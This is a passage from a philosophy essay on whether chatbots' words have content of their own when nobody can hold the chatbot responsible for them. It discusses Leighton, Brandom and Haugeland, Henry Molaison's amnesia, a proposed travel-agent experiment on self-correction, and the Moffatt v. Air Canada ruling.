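| Tortoreto | Ownership of commitments | Derived content, though of a flexible kind |
| Browning | Kant's four conditions, including a unified self | Competent use of words, but not a genuine claim |
| Butlin and Viebahn | A descriptive function and openness to sanction | Not an assertion |
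| Almotahari | Respect for the listener's goal | Not an assertion; understanding of the words in doubt |
| Leighton | A role in inference and correction; responsibility is a further matter | A real contribution, for which people are responsible |
| Williams and Bayne | Features that come in degrees | A proto-assertion |
| Arai and Tsugawa | A role in inference, with norms from feedback | Meaningful, and correct by the standard of people's feedback |
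| Cappelen and Dever | A theory of saying without human peculiarities | Probably a genuine statement |
| Hattiangadi and Schoubye | Speaker's intentions | Meaningless |
| Inherited meaning | A place in the history of the words | Meaningful |

### Does being beyond blame make words empty?

Several of these positions support an argument from responsibility to content. Put bluntly, the argument is that an act has content of the agent's own only if somebody can hold the agent responsible for it, and that nobody can hold a chatbot responsible for what it says. The chatbot's "Paris" would therefore have no content of the chatbot's own.

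Not everyone who accepts the first premise accepts the second. Butlin and Viebahn's requirements are for assertion. Almotahari accepts that a model might have beliefs and knowledge of the world, and raises a doubt only about whether it knows what its words mean. Tortoreto comes closest to the full argument by identifying original intentionality with this kind of ownership.

The second premise is doubtful. The toddler who says "Zoo!" seems to mean that she went to the zoo, though nobody would hold her responsible if it had been the park. A dying woman who names her attacker won't live to lose credibility, but a court may give her words great weight, which it couldn't do unless they meant something. A defender of the premise can reply that the woman is the *kind* of speaker whom others can hold responsible. That is true, but it loosens the connection between content and responsibility, because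 her statement then has content even though nobody can sanction her for it.

The charge of circularity applies here too, because you can't criticise Nora for saying that the capital is Lyon unless you already take her to have said that, rather than that Lyon is a pleasant city. Brandom could again answer that commitments and contents arise together in a practice. But then content depends on such a practice, and a chatbot's sentence already belongs to one. It would take a separate argument to show that everyone who contributes to the practice must also be punishable.

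Leighton distinguishes norm-sensitivity, the capacity to follow norms closely enough to adjust when something goes wrong, from norm-responsibility, the capacity to recognise oneself as bound by them. A responsible speaker owns her claims, acknowledges her errors as hers, understands the point of the reasons she gives, and bears the consequences. Leighton thinks chatbots have norm-sensitivity but completely lack norm-responsibility. Their sentences can work as commitments in a conversation, but the commitments belong to the people who develop, deploy and use the chatbots.

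The test requires less than Leighton's norm-responsibility. It requires only that an agent would withdraw "Paris" on learning that it was false, and could say what would make it false. This is close to understanding the point of a reason, but not to bearing the consequences. *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (2026) describes moral responsibility as an especially robust form of normativity that involves praise and blame. A system could fall well short of moral responsibility and still tell good objections from bad ones.

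Haugeland's requirement is harder to dismiss because it concerns the speaker's attitude to the truth. A system that accepted either "Paris" or "Lyon", depending on who was asking, would fail the test whether or not anyone could punish it. So the best version of the argument leaves out responsibility: a chatbot's words lack content if nothing in the chatbot insists on getting them right. Researchers can investigate this claim by studying how chatbots behave and what goes on inside them.

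### If the chatbot remembered

Leighton's main evidence that chatbots don't own their claims is that corrections don't carry over from one conversation to the next. A chatbot that has called Sydney the capital of Australia will accept a correction and apologise, but it may make the same mistake in a new conversation. Likewise, a chain of thought can conclude that an action is right and then, when the wording changes, that it is wrong, without the model detecting the inconsistency. Leighton therefore concludes that no genuine revision occurred.

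Some people also forget corrections. After brain surgery in 1953, Henry Molaison could no longer form lasting memories of new events. He could hold a conversation and take back a mistake, but he soon forgot that he had done so. Nobody thinks his statements were meaningless. A follower of Browning would stress that he had a life before the operation to draw on. Even so, his case suggests that someone can revise a claim without being able to remember it later.

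Many chatbots can now look up notes from earlier conversations. Leighton replies that a chatbot can retrieve a claim without owning it, because a stored note may affect the next answer in the same way as any other text. For Leighton, owning the claim would require the chatbot to identify the earlier reasoning as its own, treat it as a constraint on what it says now, and take responsibility for resolving conflicts.

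This suggests an experiment with an AI agent, a system that uses a model to carry out tasks with little supervision. Suppose an agent handles a travel agency's bookings for three months. In the first week, it tells a customer that her visa office is in Lyon. In the fifth week, while working on something else, it reads that the office is in Paris. The researchers watch whether it writes to her unprompted to correct the claim, and whether it checks if it has misled other customers.

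They could then repeat the experiment with another agent's false claim. An agent that corrected both claims equally would be sensitive to the truth but might have no special relation to its own claims. If it took more trouble to correct its own mistake, as most people would, that would be some evidence of ownership. Only the sensitivity matters for the test, since Nora would still mean something by "Paris" if she cared as much about other people's mistakes as her own.

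A long-running agent might also have something to lose. If it keeps giving customers wrong information, they will stop reading its messages, and it will make fewer bookings. Losing credibility would then frustrate its goal, whereas the thermometer has no goal. Whether this satisfies Butlin and Viebahn's third condition depends on whether pursuing a goal is a way of caring about something. If only a conscious system can care, making bookings for three months isn't enough to satisfy the condition.

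### A fact about the machine or about us?

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a British Columbia tribunal heard a case in which the airline's chatbot had misinformed a passenger about bereavement fares. The airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal disagreed and ordered the airline to compensate the passenger.

Some philosophers would say that the chatbot was speaking on the airline's behalf. Williams and Bayne describe an example from Philip Nickel in which a father sends his eight-year-old daughter to buy flour, and the father rather than the daughter is responsible for what she says in the shop. They doubt that most conversations with chatbots work this way. When someone asks a general-purpose chatbot for the capital of France, it usually isn't passing on anyone's claim.

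The tribunal could have decided differently, and a legislature could make chatbots liable for what they say, perhaps with funds set aside to pay compensation. But it is hard to believe that a change in the law could give content to a chatbot's words without changing anything in the chatbot, as it could if answerability were only a matter of such rules. It is even harder to believe that the law could take content away from a person's words. Courts in the American slave states generally refused to let enslaved people testify against white people, but what enslaved people said had no less content because of this.

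A follower of Brandom can point out that enslaved people held one another to account, regardless of how the courts treated them. People could start holding chatbots to account too, and to some extent they already do when they ask one for its reasons and complain about a bad answer. But treating something as answerable doesn't make it so unless it is a proper target of that treatment. People could also complain to a thermometer, and that wouldn't make the thermometer answerable.

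Whether a system is a proper target must therefore depend at least partly on the system itself. If the relevant feature is the ability to take in reasons and change a claim because of them, answerability adds little to the sensitivity that the test already requires. If the relevant feature is the ability to suffer from blame, a chatbot may never be answerable for anything, but that wouldn't show that it means nothing by "Paris".
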